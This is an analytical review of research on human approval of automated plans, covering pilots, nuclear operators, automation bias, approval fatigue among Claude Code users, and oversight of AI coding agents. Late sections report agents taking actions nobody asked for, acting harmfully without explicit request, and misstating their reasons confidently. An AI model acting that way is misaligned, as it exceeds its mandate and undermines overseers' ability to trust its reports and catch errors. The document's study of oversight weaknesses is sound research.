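The small number of crews cannot explain the rise in awareness, because small samples make real effects harder to detect. Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier critique of levels of automation described the effect as large, based on what appear to be the same data. The small sample does weaken the finding that performance during failures stayed the same. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they saw no logical reason to dismiss null results as uninformative, and that they suspected the effects outside the laboratory were too small to matter. A Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, could distinguish evidence that automation makes no difference from a lack of evidence either way.

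The ratings deserve more attention than Jamieson and Skraaning gave them, but they aren't enough to establish the lumberjack effect, because self-rated awareness has often been a poor measure of what people know. Still, it may be informative that experienced operators felt less involved as the procedure system did more, even in scenarios they handled well.

In their earlier critique, Jamieson and Skraaning listed a nuclear simulator experiment, with licensed operators and four degrees of procedure automation, as showing no trend in routine performance. The 2020 article, however, says that the study it describes did not measure routine performance. Both probably describe the same experiment. If so, the researchers may have first classified the crews' handling of the valve as routine performance, because the procedure system was working, and later as failure performance, because the valve was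 not working.

Both sides also rely on experiments in which they treat a non-significant difference as no difference. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave 20 experienced air traffic controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The controllers tended to do better without the aid than with an unreliable version of it, but the p-value was 0.14, so the 2014 ranking records a zero. Jamieson and Skraaning then used that zero as part of their evidence that the trade-off fades in professional work. Two of the other studies of non-students were even smaller, one with six participants and the other with three in each condition.

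### What counts as an automation failure

Most of the disagreement depends on the first objection, about the valve. If an automation failure means that the support system itself breaks, the nuclear study did not include one. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) replied that this definition is too narrow, but that counting every human misunderstanding of a machine as an automation failure would be too broad. They proposed a taxonomy with three main classes. The examples from the dispatch office are invented.

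| Class | What goes wrong | In the dispatch office |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | Part of the automation breaks: its logic, its program, its hardware or its power supply | The planner crashes, or adds up distances wrongly |
| Systemic automation failure | The automation works as designed, but something it relies on or works alongside lets it down | Van 7's battery sensor dies and the planner uses the old reading |
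| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design does not suit the person, for instance because it hides what mode it is in or gives misleading support | The screen shows "all trips within range" and hides the age of the reading |

Skraaning and Jamieson's aviation cases include Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 and Qantas Flight 72, in which automatic cockpit systems acted on incorrect information from sensors. The automation in such cases works as designed, so a narrow definition of automation failure would exclude them. It would also exclude van 7, which stops on the road even though the planner adds correctly and follows its rules. A theory of automation failure that doesn't cover this case is of little use to the dispatcher.

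The nuclear study is still not a good test of whether operators catch a machine's error. A stale battery reading corrupts the plan, so the dispatcher has to notice that the planner's advice is wrong. A stuck valve is more like a burst tyre on van 4, which creates work and may require a new schedule but gives her no reason to doubt the planner. The planner may even be a great help in finding another van. Unless the stuck valve misled the procedure system and the system passed the mistake on, the crews faced a plant fault rather than bad advice. Their results are useful for deciding how much help to give operators with such faults, which are common in control rooms.

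The taxonomy is limited because its classes overlap. Misleading advice can come from a program fault or a dead sensor, and it also appears as a breakdown between person and machine. Van 7 can go in two rows of the table. The taxonomy also doesn't predict that people will respond differently to each class, so a designer can't use it to find out which failures operators are most likely to miss.

*Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) instead sorts failures into four classes by how the interaction between person and machine goes wrong, starting from Rasmussen's distinction between skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) focuses on the information the interface gives the crew, both when automation fails and when it works as designed but an accident still follows. For van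 7, this would shift the question from whether the planner failed to whether the dispatcher could see that its reading was three hours old.

Most laboratory work has used elementary failures, which have no cause that participants could detect. Loft, Tatasciore and colleagues use them in simulations where people track vessels from a submarine with automated help, and in simulations of air traffic control. Participants can learn how often the aid is wrong but not when to expect an error. The planner's mistake with van 7 happens when a van stops reporting, which is a pattern a dispatcher could learn. She could then check for vans that have stopped reporting before approving each schedule. Participants in these experiments had no chance to form such a habit.

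## Informed consent to a single plan

A dispatcher who has learned to look for vans that have stopped reporting still has to do so when she reviews a schedule. Premise 3 predicts that the less she knows about the vans, the more bad schedules she will approve. To test this, researchers have to give people a flawed proposal and see whether they reject it.

Plan approval is a form of management by consent, so a proposal lapses if nobody answers it, whereas under management by exception it goes ahead. This protects against inattention, but not against an operator who approves a plan without knowing what she is agreeing to. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) examines this problem among airline pilots.

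For her consent to be informed, the dispatcher would need to know four things:

- **The goal.** A planner that minimizes driving time may leave an urgent parcel until last. If she thinks it puts urgent parcels first, she won't look for this.
- **The state that the plan assumes.** The schedule works only if van 7 has 60 percent of its charge.
- **The alternatives.** These include keeping the old schedule.
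- **How the machine will carry the plan out.** Suppose that accepting a schedule also cancels every charging slot that the vans had booked under the old one. The list of trips on her screen doesn't mention this.

She can know some of these and miss others. A dispatcher who knows every van's charge to the nearest percent can still be surprised by the cancelled charging slots, because she knows about the vans but not what the software did.

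### Pilots and clearances

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested consent with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control, such as permission to descend to a given altitude). Every descent included one error in what the pilot was agreeing to.

Some of the faults were goal conflicts, in which the clearance itself was the problem. The two researchers had defined two kinds in 1999. A goal conflict is inappropriate if the clearance clashes with another restriction or regulation on the flight, and impossible if it clashes with the state of the aircraft. Their example of the second kind is a clearance to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. The other faults were implementation conflicts, in which the clearance was sound but the automation carried it out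 wrongly, doing less than the pilot expected, more, or something different.

Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, so they did not refuse or stop what the automation proposed. They did worse under time pressure. They missed implementation conflicts more often than goal conflicts, and were most likely to miss them when the automation did more than they had expected.

Olson's review for the US Air Force, *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2001), describes a case of automation that does too much. When a 757 pilot enters a new landing runway, the flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it, deletes all the altitude limits for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing from the opposite direction, which needs a new descent. But if the controller has only moved the flight to a parallel runway,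 the old limits still apply. Pilots often don't notice that the computer has deleted them.

Olson's explanation is that pilots of highly automated aircraft no longer scan all their instruments in turn, but check the indications that should change if the automation is doing what they asked. This confirms efficiently that the new runway is in the computer, but gives them no reason to look at the altitude limits. In the same way, the dispatcher who accepts a schedule and then checks that all ten vans have received it would not discover the cancelled charging slots.

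Olson and Sarter in their article, and Olson in the dissertation, blame the combination of pilots' difficulty predicting what the automation would do and the poor feedback it gave them. The layout of a display can matter even when the pilot is looking at it. In the dissertation's simulator study, nearly 25 percent of the pilots who opened a computer page containing the information they needed to detect an error still missed the error. Olson attributes this to the page being cluttered with similar-looking numbers. These pilots resemble the students who opened the right readings but could not report them.

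Another of the dissertation's findings bears directly on premise 3. One version of the automation loaded clearances into the aircraft's computers, so the pilot no longer had to enter them. Pilots who used it knew less about the current state of the aircraft and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft then climbed, some lost time investigating an autopilot that they presumed was faulty. In Olson's account, less involvement led to less knowledge, then to a missed error and a slow recovery, as the argument against relying on approvers predicts. The pilots in both arrangements received the same clearances, and neither group chose them. The automatic version removed the work of entering the altitude, which perhaps makes a pilot compare it with the current one. If so, choosing a plan is only one way to stay aware of its details, and clerical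 work can be another.

Olson's (1999) dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected conflicts poorly, which makes sense, since someone who trusts the controller has little reason to question a clearance. Pilots with low trust in the automation also detected them poorly, which is surprising because distrust should make people check more. Perhaps these pilots also understood the automation less and had no clear idea what it would do next. The pilots least likely to notice inappropriate behaviour by the data-link system, which sends clearances to the cockpit as digital messages, were those with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft type. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their training and had not yet flown enough to make up for it.

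*Automation Management Strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots by Olson and Sarter, nonetheless found a strong preference for management by consent over management by exception and full automation. The pilots most often gave control as their main reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. Of those surveyed, 78.2 percent said automation had surprised them at some time.

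The pilots' preference for consent is not evidence that consent works. They wanted the power to say no, and consent gives them that whether or not they can tell when to use it. Their shift away from consent under time pressure is partly reasonable, because a busy pilot has less time to answer requests. In the simulator, though, time pressure also made pilots miss conflicts in proposals they had been asked to approve. So on a hectic descent a pilot can either approve proposals with little checking or let the automation act and object later, and neither is much of a safeguard.

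The power to refuse a proposal can also mean little when the proposal is too complicated to judge. Olson cites an experiment by Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) in which pilots planned flights with a computer aid. The aid did not account for where hazardous weather was heading, and pilots often followed its risky suggestions. Although they were free to choose another route, Olson counts this as a limit on their authority, arguing that someone who can't assess whether a decision is valid doesn't really control it.

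Pilots may evaluate a computer's suggested route differently depending on whether they see it before or after assessing the weather themselves. A pilot who has already worked out that a storm will drift across the usual route can check the suggestion against that forecast. Without a forecast of their own, pilots may only ask whether the suggested route looks acceptable, and a route that avoids the storm's present position does. Some designers therefore make people commit to their own judgement before they see the computer's.

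### Automation bias

Those pilots may have followed the aid because judging the weather was hard. People also follow a machine when the contrary evidence is easy to read. Researchers use the term automation bias for relying on a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking other evidence. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on several years of research with Kathleen Mosier, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine didn't detect it. They make a commission error when they follow a machine's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

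In the report's first experiment, 80 students did a simplified version of a pilot's work on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid was sometimes wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

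Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. For another six, it gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or the map. It was right for the remaining 88.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary events handled correctly, of 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Unannounced events missed, of 6 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | (no instructions) |
| All events handled correctly, of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

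Overall, the aid helped students handle five more events correctly. But students who used it missed about two in five of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed almost none. Students with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of the six, and 23 percent followed all of them.

Automation bias overlaps with complacency, but complacency is about how people spread their attention over time, and it can occur with a machine that gives no advice, such as an autopilot holding a course. Automation bias is about what people base a particular decision on. Either can cause an omission error. A student who has stopped watching the gauges can miss the same event as a student who assumes all is well because the aid has given no message. Commission errors are easier to tell apart from complacency because the student has noticed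 the aid's message and is acting on it.

Skitka's students also underestimated the aid's reliability. It announced 94 percent of events, and 94 percent of its instructions were correct, but on average they put both figures at about 81 or 82 percent. They thought it was wrong nearly one time in five and knew that the gauges were always right, but they usually obeyed it anyway. Excessive confidence in the aid does not easily explain this. They were busy with the joystick, and reading a message takes less effort than reading a gauge. Pilots carrying passengers might check more than these students, who were earning course credit in a laboratory where obeying a wrong instruction did no harm.

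When the dispatcher approves van 7's trip, she makes both errors. She follows the recommended schedule, and she takes the lack of a warning about van 7 to mean that there is nothing to warn about.

Premise 3 is right that people who accept bad advice are usually less informed at that moment. But the students did not lose their understanding by giving up a choice. Everything they needed was on the screen, and students without the aid used it well. Similarly, in the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, only one of the 11 students who approved a wrong diagnosis knew that the readings contradicted it. In these cases, having advice to follow seems to have left the students uninformed.

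### Involvement in an AI agent's plan

If people approve bad plans because they have been too passive, letting them work on the plan ought to help. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tried this with an AI agent that could use software tools. The agent first wrote a step-by-step plan and then, in a simulated environment, turned each main step into one action, such as booking a flight or paying a bill.

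The 248 participants, recruited online, each worked through six everyday tasks. Some could edit the plan before the agent carried it out, by rewriting, adding, deleting or splitting steps. Some could supervise the execution, seeing each action before the agent took it and then letting it proceed, sending the agent feedback or specifying another action. The four groups, of 60 to 64 people each, could edit the plan, supervise the execution, do both or do neither. Editing without supervising is the closest of the four to plan approval, though the dispatcher can also reject a schedule altogether.

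Three of the tasks came with flawed plans and three with sound ones. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent did the task correctly.

| Task | Original plan | No involvement | Execution only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
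| Set alarms | Sound | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Book flights | Sound | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average | | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

The averages hardly differ, and none of the differences between them is statistically reliable. The individual tasks tell more.

In the currency task, the user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both into one step. Since the agent took only one action per step, it always left one transaction out. The tutorial had explained this rule, and participants who could edit the plan had a button for splitting a step. Even so, only 10 to 13 percent of those cases ended correctly. Participants who supervised only the execution could have noticed the missing transaction, but by then they could not add a step.

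The alarm plan needed no changes, and participants' edits made it worse. In the group that could edit the plan but not supervise its execution, its quality fell from 5 to 4.3 on the researchers' five-point scale, and correct results fell from 95 to 75 percent. The other two sound plans also lost quality when people edited them. Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. An operator who is determined to contribute something can do harm, a drawback of involvement that is missing from the argument about approvers.

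In the Japan task, the plan was right, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request, so editing the plan could not prevent the error. Supervising the execution raised the rate of correct results from about 5 percent to more than 20 percent, but most participants still let the wrong itinerary through.

The researchers also asked everyone whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. For each flawed plan, between 79 and 97 percent of the people who could not edit plans said yes. People who could edit plans were less confident in them but no better at telling flawed plans from sound ones. They also found the work more demanding, as did those who supervised the execution. One participant said they left most of the plans alone because "they looked fine". The researchers think that the orderly, plausible text misled people.

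Their measure probably exaggerates the misplaced trust. It counts trust in any plan rated below 5 as a mistake, but the flawed plan for the credit card bill led to a correct result 78 percent of the time when left alone, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency plan is clearer evidence of misplaced trust, because it could not succeed as written and at least four in five of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it.

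The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was an old model by the time the study appeared. Newer agents would probably make fewer mistakes on such simple tasks, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. The participants' behaviour may generalise better, since newer models also write orderly and plausible plans. However, the participants were online workers earning a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result, and a person spending real money might read more carefully.

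### The case for asking first

These experiments do not show that approval is useless. Participants caught some errors, and a machine that acts without approval gives people no chance to catch any beforehand.

Attention may also benefit. The weapon-release experiment in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) put twelve experienced pilots in a flight simulator, where they followed a flight path, watched a panel of lights and gauges, and looked for ground targets, each of which called for a particular weapon. When the computer did everything except fire, the pilot had to check that both the target and the choice of weapon were right before releasing the weapon.

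Pilots reacted more quickly to the lights and gauges when they made the decision to fire. Hancock had expected full automation to produce the best performance on the other tasks, because it leaves pilots the least to do. He had also suspected that it might strain them, because they remain responsible for a weapon they can't stop. Under full automation, pilots have to keep watching the computer the whole time. Pressing the release may have let them stop watching.

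That is an argument for consent in general, but the faster reactions were to the lights and gauges, not to targeting errors. The computer did choose a wrong weapon for the last target in each automated trial, but with 12 pilots and one wrong weapon each, the experiment provides little evidence of how often people who control the release refuse a bad proposal. Endsley and Kiris, whose participants chose routes, found no reliable difference in understanding between people who had to consent and people who could only veto.

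The stronger case for consent comes from its alternative, management by exception, which Dekker and Woods (1999) studied in air traffic control in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. Planners at the time wanted to let pilots choose their own routes, with controllers stepping in only when something went wrong. To find out what stepping in would involve, the researchers gathered four controllers, a pilot and a dispatcher in front of a mock radar picture, gave them rule books for the future system, and presented them with an invented incident. In it, an aircraft heading across another stream of traffic lost its radio and altitude reporting just after it reported starting to climb.

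The group went through the possible interventions one by one:

- Taking every incoming aircraft under individual control would, one controller said, be "a mad scramble", and might space the traffic twice as far apart as necessary.
- Asking all pilots to announce each manoeuvre would bury the controller in messages.
- Controlling only the nearest aircraft would mix two systems in one piece of sky, and could push aircraft together.
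- Warning the others about the silent aircraft would be of little use when nobody knew what it was going to do.

In the end, one controller asked whether they had to do anything at all.

Dekker and Woods concluded that a supervisor who manages by exception is in a double bind. A supervisor who steps in early has too little evidence to justify it, and has to restrict many aircraft because it isn't clear which ones the problem will affect. Waiting for the evidence means taking over a situation that has deteriorated, with little time to fix it. An automatic alarm doesn't remove the dilemma, since its designer has to set it to go off either early or late. Supervisors may not learn to resolve it through experience either, because stepping in early prevents them from finding out whether it was necessary.

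Dekker and Woods say that neither training nor experience can remove the bind. This is a strong claim to rest on discussions among a handful of practitioners, who worked from static pictures with no time limit and with rules they had only just learned. But Dekker and Woods describe the choice convincingly, and their description shows the advantages of consent. A dispatcher who must approve each schedule doesn't have to decide when to step in, because the request for approval tells her when. She doesn't have to justify interfering either, since the planner needs her answer before it can go ahead and no van has yet left on the new schedule.

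This advantage lasts only until she clicks "accept", after which the vans carry out the schedule without asking her again. For the rest of the replanning cycle she is managing by exception, like the controllers. If she hears at 12:55 that van 7 is climbing a hill very slowly, she has to decide whether to call it back with parcels undelivered or wait and see. Approval can spare her this decision only if she could have found the error at 12:42.

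### Errors in the plan and errors in the world

Some errors are visible in the plan itself, such as a schedule that sends van 4 to two addresses at the same time, or a plan that puts two transactions into a step that can hold only one. To catch them, a reviewer has to read the plan carefully and know the rules it should follow. The reviewer does not need to know the current state of the vans or the bank account, so premise 3 has little bearing on these errors. The participants in He and colleagues' study mostly missed the currency error because they did not apply a rule that the researchers had taught them shortly before.

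A reviewer can catch other errors only by comparing the plan with facts from outside it. The schedule doesn't show, for example, that Van 7's battery holds 25 percent. Similarly, the clearance to "descend" to a higher altitude looks normal until the reviewer compares it with the aircraft's current altitude. Premise 3 is most plausible for errors of this kind. The pilots who missed the error in that clearance knew less about the state of their aircraft than those who caught it.

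These errors are harder to find when the fact that contradicts them is less accessible. The pilot's altitude was on a cockpit instrument, but no screen shows van 7's true charge, and the dispatcher can estimate it only if the planner shows the age of the reading. A company that tests its approvers with errors that can be checked on screen, such as double bookings, may therefore get a good result without learning whether they would catch an error like the one about van 7.

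Some errors arise only after the person approves the plan. The plan for the Japan trip was sound, but the agent later chose the wrong itinerary. He et al. examined 717 cases in which the agent started from a plan with the top rating, and 235 of them, about a third, still ended wrongly. In nearly half of these failures the agent filled in a wrong detail, and in nearly half it failed to produce a valid action. The loss of altitude limits after a runway change also happens after approval, but a pilot could predict it from knowing how the software handles a new runway, though not from knowing the aircraft's position.

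A dispatcher can't refuse a schedule for an error of this kind unless she can foresee how the planner or the vans will behave. Suppose van 2's trip is well within its range at 12:42, and at one o'clock the police close a bridge on its route. Accepting the schedule was the right decision given what anyone could have known then. She now needs to notice the closure before the van reaches the bridge, but approving the plan gave her no particular reason to look for one.

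## Approving plans again and again

At 12:52, ten minutes after the dispatcher accepted the last schedule, the planner submits another. If it has received news of the closed bridge by then, the new schedule can send van 2 by another road. Planning in short cycles thus allows mistakes to be corrected quickly. But approving a plan every ten minutes differs from approving one plan carefully, because the dispatcher has limited time for each review and gets used to accepting, and every schedule starts from the situation that earlier ones created.

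### The time a review takes

Suppose she spends 20 seconds on each van, enough to read its next trip, its charge and when the charge was measured. Ten vans take 200 seconds. A cycle lasts 600 seconds, so reviewing takes a third of her time.

That assumes she accepts every schedule. If she rejects one and the planner submits a corrected version, she has to check all ten vans again, because a change to van 7's trip may have moved its parcels to other vans. Two reviews in a cycle take 67 percent of her time. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, heard a similar complaint when they interviewed 17 software developers who use AI agents to write code. Whenever an agent fixed something, developers felt they had to review all the code again, since the agent might have changed other parts of it. Rejecting a plan therefore takes a reviewer more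 time than accepting it, which gives a busy reviewer a reason to accept.

The review load also grows quickly as the company adds vans. With twenty vans and five-minute cycles, the dispatcher would need 400 seconds of review time in every 300-second cycle.

In an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain (2004), people supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in a simulation. Those with 16 had no spare time, and their performance and situation awareness were significantly worse than with 8 or 12, at both a slow and a fast pace of work. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe this result in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* and note that performance in air traffic control studies also fell beyond 16 aircraft. They warn that the limit depends on the task, the training and the automation.

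They also describe the Patriot air-defence system, whose automatic mode gave operators about 15 seconds to veto a launch. The researchers considered this too short to work out whether a target was false or friendly. Patriot missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003. The system also had a consent mode, but crews usually left the system in automatic mode. Consent mode would have removed the deadline but not made the checks any quicker, so a crew with many targets might still have had to choose between checking properly and keeping up.

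### Prompts to replan

Cummings and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put people in a position much like the dispatcher's. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) describes the group's simulator. One operator supervises four uncrewed vehicles: two scouting aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. The vehicles search an area for targets and track the hostile ones until the operator approves a missile launch. The operator also identifies each target and marks areas to search. An automated planner proposes schedules, which the operator can accept, reject or modify.

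Cummings, Clare and Hart compared three rates of replanning in an earlier experiment, probably with the same simulator (*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, 2010). The planner prompted operators at set intervals to consider a new schedule, and they could also request one at any time. More frequent prompting increased their workload and worsened both operator and system performance. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Real-time Replanning of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) reports that about 35 percent of participants expressed frustration in surveys after each trial.

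A newer schedule uses newer information and should be better, but every prompt took operators' time away from identifying targets and approving launches.

Some operators considered a new schedule when the planner prompted them. Others ignored the prompts and called for new schedules at their own rapid pace, which raised their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. People with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the planner and performed better, while people with negative attitudes to uncrewed aircraft performed worse.

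The researchers set the prompting rate, but operators chose whether to follow the prompts. Frequent replanning may therefore have been partly a symptom of trouble, if operators who were already struggling kept asking for a new schedule, hoping it would help. Following a prompt only means looking at a proposal, so the results don't suggest that operators should accept whatever the planner offers.

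In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Maere and Clare (2010) let operators set the rate of replan alerts. Most operators changed it, and they favoured particular intervals regardless of the starting rate. More replanning led to more destroyed targets but poorer tracking, so the best rate depends on which part of the mission matters most. These experiments concern workload and mission performance, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a hurried operator will refuse a bad schedule.

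### Small changes that add up

The dispatcher naturally compares each new schedule with the one already running, which can hide a slow change. Suppose the company has promised to deliver medicine to a pharmacy by 1:00. At 9:00, the schedule has it arriving at 11:30. The planner minimizes driving, and in each cycle it can save a little driving by putting another delivery ahead of the pharmacy, which delays the medicine by five minutes. By noon, after 18 cycles, the medicine is scheduled for 1:00. At 12:10, the planner proposes 1:05, which breaks the promise.

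The dispatcher has seen a series of five-minute changes, each too small to justify a phone call. If she had compared the noon schedule with the nine o'clock one, she would have seen a delay of an hour and a half. If she questions only changes longer than *t* minutes, a delivery can slip by *n* × *t* minutes over *n* cycles without her asking about it. With *t* at ten minutes and a cycle of ten minutes, the delivery could be postponed indefinitely.

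The planner worked correctly for the goal it was given, but that goal was slightly different from hers. Clare, Cummings and colleagues explain that such planners usually use only the factors their designers chose, with fixed weights, and that participants in several earlier experiments complained that the plans didn't match their own goals. In their own experiment, operators could choose the planner's goals during the mission. When operators could select several goals at once, they had better situation awareness and more spare mental capacity, but mission performance did not differ significantly.

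Wrong data can also persist from one cycle to the next. Suppose the dispatcher refuses van 7's trip across town and accepts a short trip that uses 10 points of charge. The planner subtracts 10 from the recorded 60 percent and calculates 50, but the van has 15. The next schedule starts with the same 35-point error.

If she had accepted the long trip, van 7 would have been stranded, and the planner might then have sent van 3 to collect van 7's parcels, although van 3 was already furthest behind. Given where the vans were by then, this might have been the best schedule available, and she would have been right to accept it. Van 3's customers would then have waited longer because of a mistake in an earlier plan.

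Falling back on the old schedule also protects her less as the day goes on. At nine o'clock, the old schedule may be one she has checked thoroughly. By noon, it is the result of many small changes, and refusing the next one leaves all the others in place.

The schedule in force may not be the one the operator approved. In the simulator that Clare, Cummings and colleagues describe, vehicles can swap tasks without waiting for the ground station. This lets them react quickly, but after a swap, an operator who remembers only the approved schedule has outdated information.

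Replanning corrects many errors too. If traffic delays van 4, the van's position shows the delay ten minutes later, and the planner can adjust. The errors that last are mostly those that new data don't reveal, such as a sensor that has stopped reporting or a goal that leaves out the promise to the pharmacy, and these are the ones the company most needs a person to catch.

Developers who use coding agents describe something similar. One told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent would make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere, leaving a "hodgepodge". Another said that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent started doing things nobody had asked for. These recollections show that the problem occurs but not how often. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) quotes a developer who, as a precaution, required a detailed architecture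 plan and returned to it at every step. For the dispatcher, this would mean comparing the noon schedule with the one from nine o'clock.

### The chance that a bad plan gets through

Even if each cycle is low-risk, many cycles together may not be. Suppose 0.5 percent of schedules are bad and the dispatcher catches 60 percent of those. The chance that a bad schedule arrives and passes in a given cycle is 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002, or one in 500. The chance that this happens at least once in 480 cycles, which is ten eight-hour shifts, is

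1 − (1 − 0.002)⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 0.62.

So there is about a 62 percent chance that at least one bad schedule gets through.

This calculation assumes that what happens in one cycle does not change the odds in the next. A dead battery sensor violates that assumption, because it can spoil every schedule until someone notices. Suppose instead that bad schedules come in runs of six, an hour at a time, and that the dispatcher either spots the fault at once or misses it for the whole hour. The ten shifts then contain 80 independent hours, and the chance that she misses at least one fault falls to 1 − 0.998⁸⁰, or about 15 percent. But when she does miss one, she approves six bad schedules in a row, so the average number of bad approvals over the ten shifts is still 0.96.

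The dispatcher's habits also violate the assumption. If hundreds of good schedules reduce her catch rate to 20 percent, the chance that she approves at least one bad schedule in 480 cycles is about 85 percent. A visible failure can have the opposite effect, as it did on the students in the life-support experiment.

### Approval fatigue

Some of the most direct evidence on how people's checking changes over many approvals comes from users of AI coding agents, who may answer dozens of approval requests a day. These agents have spread quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31 percent of developers reported using AI agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59 percent did.

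The AI company Anthropic makes one such agent, Claude Code. By default, it used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after many requests.

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of requests to run individual actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic published this figure in August 2026, when it announced that an automated check would replace most of these requests by default for many users. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic doesn't report how long users spend on each request, which would help to distinguish a quick, competent reading from automatic approval.

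Anthropic also ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

This decline fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest. Roughly five in six testers approved the command even early on, before fatigue had much time to develop, so repetition seems to have made already poor checking worse.

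The testers worked in an artificial environment where nothing of theirs was at risk, and people might be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish results that favoured the automated check. Its comparison of real use is weaker evidence, because it did not randomly assign users to a mode and an AI model graded the harm. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check.

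Repeated requests also lead people to give standing permission. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some kinds of command without asking. Almost all of these rules were broad enough to let it run practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A company that relies on management by consent may therefore find that its users have let the agent act without asking them.

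Users respond very differently to plans, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude Code presents for approval. Plans are rarer than requests to run commands, and they describe what the user is about to get, so the user has a reason to read them. But a rejection may only mean that the user has changed their mind or wants a different design, so the rate doesn't show how many bad plans users catch.

Each of the dispatcher's schedules is a plan whose contents matter to her. But she receives 48 of them in a shift, nearly all good and similar to the one before, so they also resemble a stream of routine commands. She will therefore probably read the fortieth less closely than the 39 percent figure suggests.

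### The plan as a stand-in for the work

Users who read a plan carefully may rely on it too much. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. They judged the finished work largely by the plan, which was much easier to check than the code. One said of the agent's activity, "I don't care what it does in between." Most of the developers rarely watched an agent while it worked.

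*The Work Behind Delegation* helps explain why. Developers put most of their supervisory effort into the plan so they would have less to supervise later, and the plan then served as the agent's instructions. They had agents interview them about missing details, or used several agents and looked for weak assumptions where the agents disagreed. Because they helped choose what the agent would do rather than only approving it, they probably understand the plan better than a dispatcher who receives a finished schedule.

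But the Plan-Then-Execute study found that an agent can still go wrong when it starts from a good plan. An agent's account of its work isn't an independent check either. One of the interviewed developers estimated that an agent was wrong about its reasons 10 percent of the time, and said it sounded just as confident when it was wrong.

Some developers did check the work itself. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Others relied on automatic tests, which check only the cases they cover. Reading an agent's code can also be slow. One developer spent a long time changing a font size because, in effect, someone else had written the code. This supports premise 2, that not choosing lowers understanding, though this developer had not written the code either.

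The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. All regularly used agents, and most gave them fairly small tasks. Treating the plan as the work may be a sensible shortcut for a small task that a developer can test in a minute. It is riskier for the dispatcher, who can't test a schedule until the vans are on the road.

### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

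Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these problems get worse the longer a person supervises. Overseeing an agent takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work. They say extended use of AI weakens all three, so "oversight degrades the overseer." They extend Bainbridge's argument about automated plants to AI agents.

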